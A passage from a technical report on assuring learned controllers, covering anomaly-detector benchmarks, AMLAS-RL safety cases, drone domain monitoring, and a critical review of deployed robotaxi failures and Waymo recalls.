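| 60% | 0.826 | 0.397 |
| 90% | 0.882 | 0.287 |
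| 120% | 0.927 | 0.170 |

The experiment did not measure at which of these strengths the lander begins to crash, so the table does not show how well PEDM detects the dangerous changes. If the lander crashes only when movements more than double, PEDM detects those changes fairly well, but if a 30% increase is enough to crash it, PEDM is weak over most of the range where a warning would be useful.

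A failure limit also depends on the scenario. The campus robot has to stop within 1 m to avoid a pedestrian. By the formula for its braking distance, the smallest friction coefficient that allows this is approximately

μ = v² / (2g · 1 m) + slope,

where the slope counts as positive when the robot drives downhill.

| Scenario | Smallest grip at which the robot stops in time |
|---|---|
| Level path, 4 km/h | 0.06 |
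| 6% downhill, 4 km/h | 0.12 |
| Level path, 6 km/h | 0.14 |
| 6% downhill, 6 km/h | 0.20 |

Wet leaves, with a grip of 0.1, are safe only in the first of these four scenarios. If the robot was trained on surfaces with a grip of at least 0.3, a perfect novelty detector would stop it on anything more slippery. On a level path at 6 km/h, the detector would stop it needlessly on every surface with a grip between 0.14 and 0.3.

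For a trained policy there is no such formula, so the team has to run simulations. It could start with the range from 0 to 0.7, test the middle value, and keep halving the range that contains the limit. After seven rounds, that range is about 0.005 wide. With 300 trips per round, enough to bound the failure rate at 1% if none fails, one scenario takes 2,100 simulated trips. This is feasible for a few dozen scenarios but not for every combination of conditions in the domain.

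The search also assumes there is only one limit. This was not true of the balancing policy, which did worse in a middle range of pole lengths than on either side. A robot might also handle dry and very slippery paths but fail on moderately slippery ones, perhaps because it recognizes ice and slows down but mistakes damp leaves for dry ground. Halving the range could miss such a gap, so the team should also test values spread across the whole range.

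### When the mixture of anomalies changes

Across the experiments, different detectors suit different changes, and small changes are harder to recognize than large ones. Delayed readings in the lunar lander were difficult for every detector, both in the original benchmark and in the later ACTI study. The ranking of the same detectors varied between studies. With noisy readings, Aljaafari and colleagues found DEXTER far ahead of PEDM, by 0.81 to 0.62, whereas in the ACTI study PEDM was slightly ahead, by 0.917 to 0.905. The two comparisons used different environments, anomalies and normal data, so the results could both be correct.

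The choice of anomalies alone can reverse a ranking of detectors. In the lunar-lander results, PEDM averages 0.78 on four anomalies (delayed readings, gradual drift and the two other changes in dynamics), while time-series features average 0.68. On the other five, time-series features lead by about 0.97 to 0.95. PEDM comes first overall because the benchmark gives all nine anomalies equal weight. If the first four had less than about 16% of the total weight, time-series features would come first. The ACTI study used four of the other five anomalies, and time-series features beat PEDM in the lunar lander by 0.913 to 0.885.

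In service, nobody knows the mixture, and some conditions will be unlike any in the test. Suppose a detector catches a share D of the tested kinds of anomaly, in the proportions in which they occur in service, and a share q of future anomalies belongs to other kinds. The share it catches overall is then somewhere between

(1 − q) · D and (1 − q) · D + q.

With D = 0.95 and q = 0.3, the range is from 0.665 to 0.965. Testing more detectors or more policies on the same anomalies does not narrow it. No detector trained only on familiar data can catch every novel condition, so the team cannot assume that the result for the other kinds will be near the top of the range.

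Sinha and colleagues call for shared tests with held-out scenarios that resemble the failures of a mature robot in real use. To make a small test of this kind, the campus team's supervisors could record every surprise during a year of service, and its engineers could withhold these cases from whoever designs the next detector. The test would then contain real cases from the campus, in roughly the proportions in which people notice them. It would still miss rare conditions and those that nobody noticed.

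## Worked safety cases for learned components

To use test results like these in a safety case, engineers have to connect them to a claim about one particular system. Few complete safety cases have been published. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, explains that publishing a safety case may reveal a critical system's design to competitors or attackers, and that writing one by hand takes a large team a long time. Researchers have nevertheless published arguments for two learned controllers, one in a simulated delivery vehicle and one in a model car. Others have studied perception components that find people in images, which are not controllers because they do not choose actions.

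### AMLAS for reinforcement learning

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a 2021 method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine-learning component during its development. It has six stages, each ending in an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and produces 34 items of evidence. SACE, from the same university, covers the whole system.

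AMLAS suits supervised learning from fixed datasets. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning policies as AMLAS-RL.

| Stage | What the team does | Change for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the system and its environment, and assigns safety requirements to the component | None |
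| 2. Safety requirements | Translates the requirements into terms that engineers can implement | They concern sequences of actions and overlap with those for the whole system |
| 3. Data management | Specifies what the data must contain | Plans for training, internal tests and verification replace the datasets |
| 4. Model learning | Trains and compares candidate models | The development log includes the reward function |
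| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model | An independent team follows the verification plan and looks for unsafe behaviour that the reward may hide |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model within the complete system | The log of errors has to cover sequences of states |

The requirements for a policy differ from those for a classifier because nobody knows the correct action in every state. An engineer can specify how often an image classifier may miss a tumour, but has to judge a policy by the outcomes of its actions.

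The safety case addresses the operating domain mainly in stage 3 of AMLAS, which requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For a policy trained in a simulator, the simulated sensor readings and physics must match the real ones, the policy must visit the important states often enough during training, and the simulator must cover the operating environment. The developers do not see the verification plan while they work, so they cannot tune the policy to it.

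AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct and leaves the wider safety case to provide evidence for them. If the campus team's hazard analysis omitted wet leaves, the team's policy could pass all six stages without driving on them.

### A simulated delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the process on a simulated delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending much time in eight unsafe zones, which might represent areas where radiation damages the goods. The positions of these objects are random in every mission. The vehicle has 16 range sensors for each of the goal, the zones and the obstacle, so the policy receives 48 numbers, and it outputs two wheel speeds. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and loses one per time step, whatever it does.

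The team sets three requirements:

- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions.
- It spends at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

The 20-step limit comes from a HAZOP, in which the team judged that about 20 steps in total could endanger the goods. The collision limit protects the people who would have to retrieve a damaged vehicle.

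In training, the policy earns points for getting closer to the goal. It loses 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. This reward does not encode the 20-step limit, since the penalty for the 21st step in a zone is the same as for the first.

| | Required | Internal tests | General verification | Starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 5,000, to build the model |
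| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The independent team started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle in the tests near it. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle complies in general but cannot meet the first two requirements from these starting positions, and they recommend returning to stage 3. The worked example therefore ends without an argument for deployment. This is a strength, because a process that never rejects a policy would provide little assurance.

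### What the trials establish

The success rates are less conclusive than this verdict suggests. For a success rate p in n trials, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

The 304 successes in 500 general trials give a 95% confidence interval of 56.5% to 65.1%, and the 144 successes in 250 trials near the obstacle give 51.5% to 63.7%. Both intervals contain the required 60%, so the trials do not show that the vehicle meets the requirement in general or that it fails near the obstacle. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would still reach 60% in about one in five sets of 500 trials. If the true rate is 60.8%, the team would need about 14,300 trials to raise the lower end of the interval to 60%, which is feasible in a simulator.

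The collision rate is clearer. Its interval in the general trials runs from about 3% to 7%, well below the limit. Near the obstacle it runs from about 4% to 11%, so the true rate there could be above or below the limit.

The average time in unsafe zones cannot show that the second requirement is met, because that requirement limits each mission to 20 steps in the zones. If one mission in ten spent 110 steps there and the others spent 5, the average would be 15.5, almost exactly the reported figure, even though a tenth of the missions spent more than five times the limit. The team should have counted the missions that exceeded 20 steps.

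In another 33.8% of missions in the general trials, the vehicle neither reached the goal nor hit the obstacle, presumably because it ran out of energy. A slightly larger battery might not help much, since successful missions in the internal tests used only about 89 of the 250 energy units on average. A vehicle that gets stuck or drives in circles would produce similar figures, and engineers would want to know which of these happened before they retrain it.

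The team estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 trials of the same policy in the same simulator, so the model checking is not independent confirmation. The model also reduces the vehicle's state to mission status, remaining energy, and distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The printed properties contain a mistake. The paper defines status 2 as a collision and status 3 as arrival, but requires status 2 on at least 60% of missions and status 3 on at most 10%, so the properties as printed require the vehicle to crash on most missions. The reported results suggest that the team checked the intended properties, but a confidence argument for this evidence should show that someone has compared the formulas with the requirements.

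### A simulator assumed to be perfect

Imrie and colleagues state that the vehicle's dynamics and environment can be "perfectly captured" by the simulator, Safety-Gymnasium. Their example therefore assumes that the context assumption holds and does not test it. Because the example defines the simulated physics as accurate and the simulated environment as complete, the vehicle cannot encounter unrecognized conditions in its domain or leave that domain.

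This simplification is reasonable for explaining a process, but it removes the hardest part of the argument. A real vehicle might use more energy uphill, carry dirt on its sensors or meet two obstacles at once. The independent team could not have found any of these problems because it could vary only what the simulator contained. Even its starts near the obstacle were possible in training, which placed objects at random, so they revealed a possible weakness in familiar conditions.

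Imrie and colleagues recognize that the requirements may omit something. A policy might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which would satisfy all three requirements but could damage goods loaded in a certain way. They would look for such behaviour in stage 6, when the vehicle performs the whole delivery. They also plan to repeat the study with a physical robot trained in simulation, where they will need evidence that the simulation matches the physical environment.

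### A model car at a junction

The second controller drives a Quanser QCar, a scale-model vehicle used for teaching and research. Other researchers had already trained its policy to cross a four-way junction that had no traffic lights, and Sivakumar wrote a safety case for the finished component.

The domain is limited to up to four model cars crossing an otherwise empty indoor junction. The car with the learned controller can turn left, turn right or go straight, while the others go straight. Each of the other cars drives at one of five speeds from 0.3 to 1.5 m/s and follows either a conservative or an aggressive policy, which is not given to the controller in advance.

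Sivakumar's thesis begins with the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, which combines each function with a possible malfunction and a driving situation. Each combination is rated by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. The analysis led to two goals, which were to prevent collisions with other vehicles and unintended acceleration. From these, Sivakumar derives two requirements. The car must slow down if it detects a coming collision, and it must not cross if it observes another car in the collision area.

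Both requirements depend on detection, so if the laser scanner misses another car, the controller can drive into it without violating either. Neither requirement covers acceleration when no other car is in view, although the second goal seems to require it.

The component must also avoid collisions with a success rate of at least 96% and perform as expected in every situation within the domain. The evidence in the thesis consists of four scenarios from the original researchers, all without a collision. If each ran once, the results are compatible with a collision rate of up to 53%. Showing a success rate of 96% with 95% confidence takes 74 crossings without a collision, and even that rate allows one collision in 25. Four scenarios are also few for this domain. Three other cars with two policies and five speeds each, and three directions for the controlled car, give

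(2 × 5)³ × 3 = 3,000

combinations, without counting differences in when the cars arrive.

The thesis applies only stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS and produces ten items of evidence instead of 34. Sivakumar omits the stages on data, learning and verification because the original researchers had finished that work. This is a weak reason, because an assessor still needs to know what the training covered, and a finished policy can still be verified independently.

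The argument's one explicit assumption is that the hazard analysis correctly identified the component's safety requirements, and there is no separate support for it. The rest of the context depends on people controlling the room. This is adequate for a laboratory, where someone can keep out pedestrians and pick up a dropped cable, but on a public road the assumption that every driver follows one of two policies would need its own evidence.

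### SMIRK: a detector for pedestrians

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages of AMLAS to the pedestrian detection component of SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in an industrial driving simulator. SMIRK's neural network divides each camera image into a grid, predicts boxes around possible objects and estimates how likely each box is to contain a pedestrian.

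The researchers chose a minimal ODD and still produced a large safety case, with the full set of 34 items. Sivakumar says the project took about two years. This gives some idea of the work involved in extending the domain, because new conditions may require new data, tests and arguments.

A small domain makes it easier to list the relevant conditions, but the network may still receive unfamiliar images. SMIRK therefore combines a carefully specified design with an out-of-distribution detector at runtime. Borg and colleagues also test the braking system as a whole, because testing the network alone misses many safety violations.

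"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" reports that synthetic data from a simulator particularly limit the validity of negative examples, which for SMIRK are things that are not pedestrians. This is probably because a simulator contains only the objects that somebody has modelled, while a real road also has bin bags, statues and shadows that the network might mistake for people. A simulator used to train a reinforcement learning policy has the same limitation.

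Borg and colleagues also report that the formula they used to choose between trained networks involved essential trade-offs, so the whole team had to agree on it. Designers of a policy make similar choices when they set the reward. In the delivery example, the penalty for a collision equals the penalty for 100 steps in an unsafe zone, and the safety case should include the reason for this.

### Flight tests inside and outside a domain

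In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested an operational design domain in flight. At the German Aerospace Center, they fitted a six-rotor drone with a camera and a neural network for detecting people on a landing pad. They used the drone to represent an air taxi, which must not land on anyone, and mannequins to represent the people.

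The researchers distinguish the domain of the aircraft from the narrower domain of its learned component, and they deliberately flew outside the narrower one.

| | Aircraft's domain | Component's domain | Test flights outside the component's domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | 10, 15 and 80 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° | 45° forwards and backwards |

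They set the limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. One monitor compares height, speed, camera angle and position with the domain. Another checks each image for brightness, saturation, edges and entropy, a measure of how varied its pixel values are. If x is the list of these four values, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance in the training images, the distance from training is

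D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This distance takes into account that some properties vary together. The system treats the network's output as trustworthy only when neither monitor objects.

Twelve flights produced 6,993 images. The researchers labelled 587 of them, which contained 684 mannequins, and compared the network's boxes with their own.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
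| Flights within the component's domain | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Precision is the share of the network's boxes that matched a mannequin, and recall is the share of mannequins that it found. Since the figures for all flights include the flights within the domain, recall outside the domain must have been below 0.51. This is good evidence that the written domain separates better conditions from worse ones, but weaker evidence for its exact limits. The only flight above 50 m was at 80 m, so performance might begin to fall at 45 m or at 75 m.

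A recall of 0.87 is also hard to translate into safety. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so if the network misses a person once, it will probably miss them in the next image too. The chance of missing the same person in five consecutive images is therefore probably much higher than the figure for independent errors, which is about four in 100,000. But recall can also understate safety, because a box that overlaps a mannequin too little counts as a miss even though it might still stop a landing.

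An air taxi has to descend through the last 20 m to land, but the component's domain excludes that part of the flight. Another system or the pilot must protect anyone who walks onto the pad during that descent. Writing down the domain makes this gap easy to see.

For the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The blurred images had normal brightness, saturation and entropy, but their edge values never exceeded 0.01, while no other image fell below 0.1. A threshold between those values would have separated all the blurred images from the rest. But the researchers knew about the tape, and the blur was strong. A scratch or a little condensation might be harder to recognize.

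The monitors were not connected to the autopilot. In the proposed design, a warning light tells the pilot that conditions are outside the domain, and the pilot can inspect the image and abort the landing. In a later abstract, *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) propose generating both the test scenarios and the monitor from one formal model of the ODD. This would keep the two consistent, but both would omit any condition missing from the model.

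### From perception to control

Much of the flight monitor would work for the campus robot, which also has measurable limits on speed, light and slope. The robot's team could also copy the practice of deliberately testing outside the limits, for example by driving the robot at 8 km/h or at dusk, with dummies on the path instead of people.

The response to an alarm is harder to transfer from the drone to a moving robot. The drone can discard a doubtful image and wait for the next one, although the landing logic must not treat a discarded image as showing an empty pad. A moving robot always needs a command, so if a monitor rejects the policy's action, another controller has to provide one immediately, starting from whatever position the policy has left the robot in.

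A policy is also harder to evaluate than an image detector. A person can mark the mannequins in an image and count the detector's errors, but most states have no agreed correct action. A policy's errors change what it encounters next, so engineers have to test it over whole trips, which produce far fewer independent results than images do.

### Where the cases leave unknown conditions

The four pieces of work differ in what supports their context and in how they treat conditions outside it.

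| Component | Support for the context | Treatment of conditions outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicle | A simulator assumed to be perfect | Cannot arise in the example |
| Model car | A controlled room and a hazard analysis assumed to be correct | No response specified |
| SMIRK | A simulator and a minimal ODD | An OOD detector looks for unfamiliar inputs |
| Landing-pad detector | Training data, engineering judgement and flight tests | Two monitors warn a pilot |

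The flight tests come closest to listing unknowns. Before choosing image properties, the researchers interviewed perception experts about what can go wrong with an image, such as overexposure, haze or a damaged sensor. Haider and colleagues' step about possible unknowns calls for this kind of search. The researchers then tested one item, blur, and found that three of their four properties did not reveal it. The model car's hazard analysis also produced a list, but nobody tested whether it was complete. The delivery vehicle's verification team chose one difficult situation to test and did not list unknown ones.

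The two controllers have the least provision for conditions outside their domains, although controllers need a fallback most urgently. In 2018, Bragg and Habli identified how and when a reinforcement-learning system should fail safe as an open challenge. Imrie and colleagues mention a shield that would replace a dangerous action with one known to be safe, but only as a possible remedy if later tests reveal a fault. Such a shield would still require knowing which action is safe in conditions that the simulator never contained.

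## The record of deployed automated vehicles

Automated vehicles on public roads encounter conditions that no simulator contained, so their failures can reveal which assumptions about a domain were wrong. A robotaxi is only partly a learned controller, because it combines trained networks, which may identify objects or predict how other road users will move, with hand-written rules, maps and instructions from remote staff. Public reports seldom show which part failed. A company that recalls vehicles in the United States files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has a field for the cause of the defect on its form. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, left that field blank in its 2026 reports on flooded roads and freeway construction zones.

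The reports usually do describe what the vehicle did, which is enough for a rough sorting into four kinds of failure:

- Condition not listed: the designers made no provision for it.
- Listed but not recognized: the designers provided for the condition, but the vehicle did not notice it.
- Recognized but mishandled: the vehicle noticed the condition and responded badly.
- Fallback unsafe: the action that was supposed to make the vehicle safe caused harm or a new danger.

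"Recognized" refers here to the vehicle, whereas in R(recognized) and R(unrecognized) it referred to the analysts.

### Two earlier collisions

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 mph, a car travels 110 m in that time, and it can brake to a stop on dry asphalt in about 30 m. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the history it needed to predict her path. The investigators also found that the design made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

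In a safety case, "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks" would have been a context assumption, and it is plainly false on city streets. A design can therefore omit a common condition. The software also predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited a second before acting because Uber had wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. The remaining fallback was a test driver, who had been looking at a phone.

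On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor side collision, but with a person under the car, the only safe response was to stay still.

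Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. NHTSA later fined the company because its first reports had left out that one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian. Outsiders who classify failures from company reports would have missed that the vehicle's fallback maneuver had failed.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

The main source for the flooding case is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 6 May. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." Floodwater then carried it into Salado Creek (Texas Public Radio, 2026). Nobody was hurt.

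Later that day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. On 24 April, its Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. On higher-speed roads, the vehicles might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable.

The fault therefore lay in the car's response to the water rather than in detection, so a better water detector alone would not have kept the car out of the creek. The Next Web explains that the decision system had no condition that would make it stop for water. This explanation fits the events, but Waymo's report does not include it.

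The word "potentially" deserves attention, because the car may not have known how deep the water was. Let q be the probability that the water is too deep, H the probability of harm if the car enters deep water, and S the probability of harm if it stops in its lane. Stopping is safer when

q · H > S.

With invented values of one in ten for H and one in 1,000 for S, the car should stop as soon as its estimated probability of deep water exceeds 1%. S is larger on fast roads, where other cars may hit a stopped one from behind. This might explain why the defect concerned only higher-speed roads, but Waymo gave no reason.

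As an interim remedy, Waymo "modified the approved scope of operation" to exclude additional conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. The approved scope of operation is an operational design domain (ODD) under another name, so the interim remedy narrowed the ODD but did not change how the cars responded to flooding. All the affected cars had the restrictions on the day of the incident. NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

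Narrowing the domain can reduce risk if it keeps cars away from water. Weather is only a proxy for the depth of water on a particular road, which is what matters. It would have been a good proxy on 20 April, because San Antonio had two flash-flood warnings in effect, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*.

It worked less well in Atlanta a month later. Claims Journal (2026) reported that an unoccupied Waymo car drove into a flooded road on 20 May and got stuck, and that the company suspended service in the city. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued an advisory, and that such alerts were only one of its inputs. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as from a broken water main. A weather limit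 would not keep a car away from a broken main, so the car's own response to water would have to be safe.

A rider in Atlanta also told the newspaper that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church parking area. If her account is right, the fallback created the danger. Pulling over is a sound fallback only if the roadside is safer than the road, but in a flood the roadside may be lower and so under deeper water.

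### Ending a stop too soon

Two other recalls concern cars that stopped correctly and then set off again too early. STPA, the hazard analysis that examines each control command, classifies this as a command that ends too soon.

Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses. Drivers in the US must generally wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo stated that cars that had stopped for a bus, or were stopping, could proceed before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted the arm. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

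This time Waymo gave a cause, which *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes. The company had designed its cars to avoid impeding public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the way and drive on to clear the path. Keeping out of a bus's way is reasonable when the bus needs to move, but it defeats the purpose of waiting when children are getting off. Each requirement may look harmless when reviewed separately. The account still does not show whether the determination came from a trained network or a written rule.

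A Waymo car also mishandled an officer's hand signals. The most detailed account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car-enthusiast website AutoSpies. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before losing sight of the officer.

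An instruction to wait still applies when the person who gave it is out of sight. In a Markov decision process, the state has to include the last instruction; otherwise, two situations that require opposite actions can have the same state. This applies to both hand-written and learned rules. This car would have passed a test that checked only whether it stops at a hand signal.

### Closed freeway lanes

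In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel because they might enter construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs that it did not recognize and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detect and respond to closures.

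On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to Waymo, the driving system had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had not recognized the construction zone, or both. A car that does not recognize a closure needs better perception or better information about planned works, but better perception may not help a car that sees the cones and treats another hazard as more important. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, says the car sped up despite construction signs and lights.

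Twelve of the 13 entries took place on two days. Such clustering is expected when every car in a fleet runs the same software, because if one car mishandles a closure, the next will probably mishandle it too. The entries are therefore far from independent, and a month without entries may mean only that the cars' routes had no closures of the kind they mishandle.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June. By 29 June, all driverless cars had the update. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also arranged for more help from remote staff.

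On 5 November, according to the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* in The Straits Times, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. A day later, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then withdrew its driverless cars from freeways elsewhere.

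Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for hand signals. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. The closed-lane recall lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision. Its interim remedy again narrows the domain, by excluding all freeways.

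### Conditions that returned after a remedy

The closed-lane recall concerns a condition that Waymo already knew about and had supposedly remedied. In a statement included in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV stressed that the November incidents came after corrective actions for those in May. Problems with school buses and floods also recurred. For the hand-signal recall, by contrast, the public record shows no earlier remedy that failed.

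| Condition | Remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | Software update, completed in November 2025 | Further illegal passes, including in January 2026 |
| Flooded roads | Weather limits and map changes, 20 April 2026 | A car stuck in Atlanta on 20 May |
| Closed freeway lanes | Measures after the April entries | Seven entries on 18 May |
| Closed freeway lanes | Software update, 16 to 29 June 2026 | Eleven entries from 1 October to 9 November |
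| Police hand signals | Software update, completed on 6 November 2026 | No repeat reported by the end of November |

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November into whether the school bus remedy was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January, one of which involved a bus on a special-needs route.

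Whether a condition has "returned" depends on how finely it is described. A list may have a single entry for "a closed freeway lane", but closures differ in their cones, signs, lighting and surrounding traffic. Waymo described the autumn cases as unusual circumstances. The June update may have fixed how the cars handle the cone arrangement that caused trouble in May, but not how they handle others. That would be an improvement, but it would not justify removing the entry from the list.

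The attempt to pass the highway patrol shows how narrow a remedy can be. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", so the documented improvement would not have applied to police slowing traffic on an open freeway. It is unclear whether the cars had another rule for that situation.

Field evidence that a remedy works also takes time to collect. Even if entries into closed lanes are independent, a fleet needs about three months of freeway driving without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen below one a month. Waymo began resuming freeway driving nine days after it started installing the update. Its confidence in June must therefore have come mainly from simulation and supervised tests, whose results depend on which closures the testers included.

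### Sorting the cases

| Case | Kind of failure | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Not listed | The delay before braking and the inattentive driver also contributed |
| Cruise, 2023 | Fallback unsafe | The software also misjudged the impact |
| School buses, 2025 | Recognized but mishandled | The cause of the later incidents may differ |
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Recognized but mishandled | The car may have misjudged the depth |
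| Phoenix closures, April 2026 | Listed but not recognized | Waymo may have made no provision for such signs |
| Hand signal, May 2026 | Recognized but mishandled | None about the first stop; the officer was hidden later |
| Bay Area closures, May 2026 | Not recognized, mishandled or both | Waymo's account allows all three |
| Atlanta flood, May 2026 | Listed but not recognized | The car itself may have detected the water |
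| Taxi in a flooded parking area, May 2026 | Fallback unsafe | The account comes from one rider |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Unclear | The public accounts do not describe what the cars detected |

For Atlanta, the failure to recognize was in the weather controls, which did not place the flooded streets outside the approved scope in time.

Tempe is the only case in which the designers clearly had not provided for the condition. This is only weak evidence that better lists would have prevented few of these failures. The NTSB could examine how Uber had designed its software, whereas nobody outside Waymo can read the company's hazard analyses. Recall reports also use broad descriptions. A list that included "construction zones" may still have omitted cones in the adjacent lane, and one that included "school buses" may have omitted a waiting car that tries to get out of the way. With more specific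 descriptions, several cases in the table could move to "not listed".

The table shows that detecting an unusual condition is not enough. In the San Antonio, school bus and officer cases, the cars had detected what mattered and had begun to respond. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that flagged the flooded road would have given the San Antonio car no new information.

### Crash rates for the whole fleet

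These failures come from a fleet that appears to have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The measured difference between automated and human crash rates depends on which human drivers the researchers choose for comparison. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a detailed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took the fleet's crashes from Waymo's reports to NHTSA and estimated human crash rates from police reports and mileage in the same cities. They used only surface streets and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries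 than the human benchmark.

One objection is that police reports miss many minor crashes, which researchers then have to estimate. This matters less for serious injuries, which people usually report. Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, often in old cars. A study by employees of Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses the age of the cars. It found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 90% fewer injury insurance claims than recent human-driven models. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would still be harder to beat than the average driver.

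The authorship of both studies is a reason for caution, since the company also supplies the mileage. NPR reported that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim. It calls them independent, but they may not be independent of each other, because Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter, has also published in Ars Technica. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Together, these findings are good evidence that the cars injure fewer people per mile on the city streets where they have driven. The differences are large enough that these objections probably would not reverse them.

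The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was then adding about two million a week. At that pace it would have reached about 240 million by November 2026, or more if weekly mileage rose as the fleet grew. By the rule of three, a system needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, so 240 million miles would fall slightly short even if there had been no deaths.

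### Rare conditions within a low average

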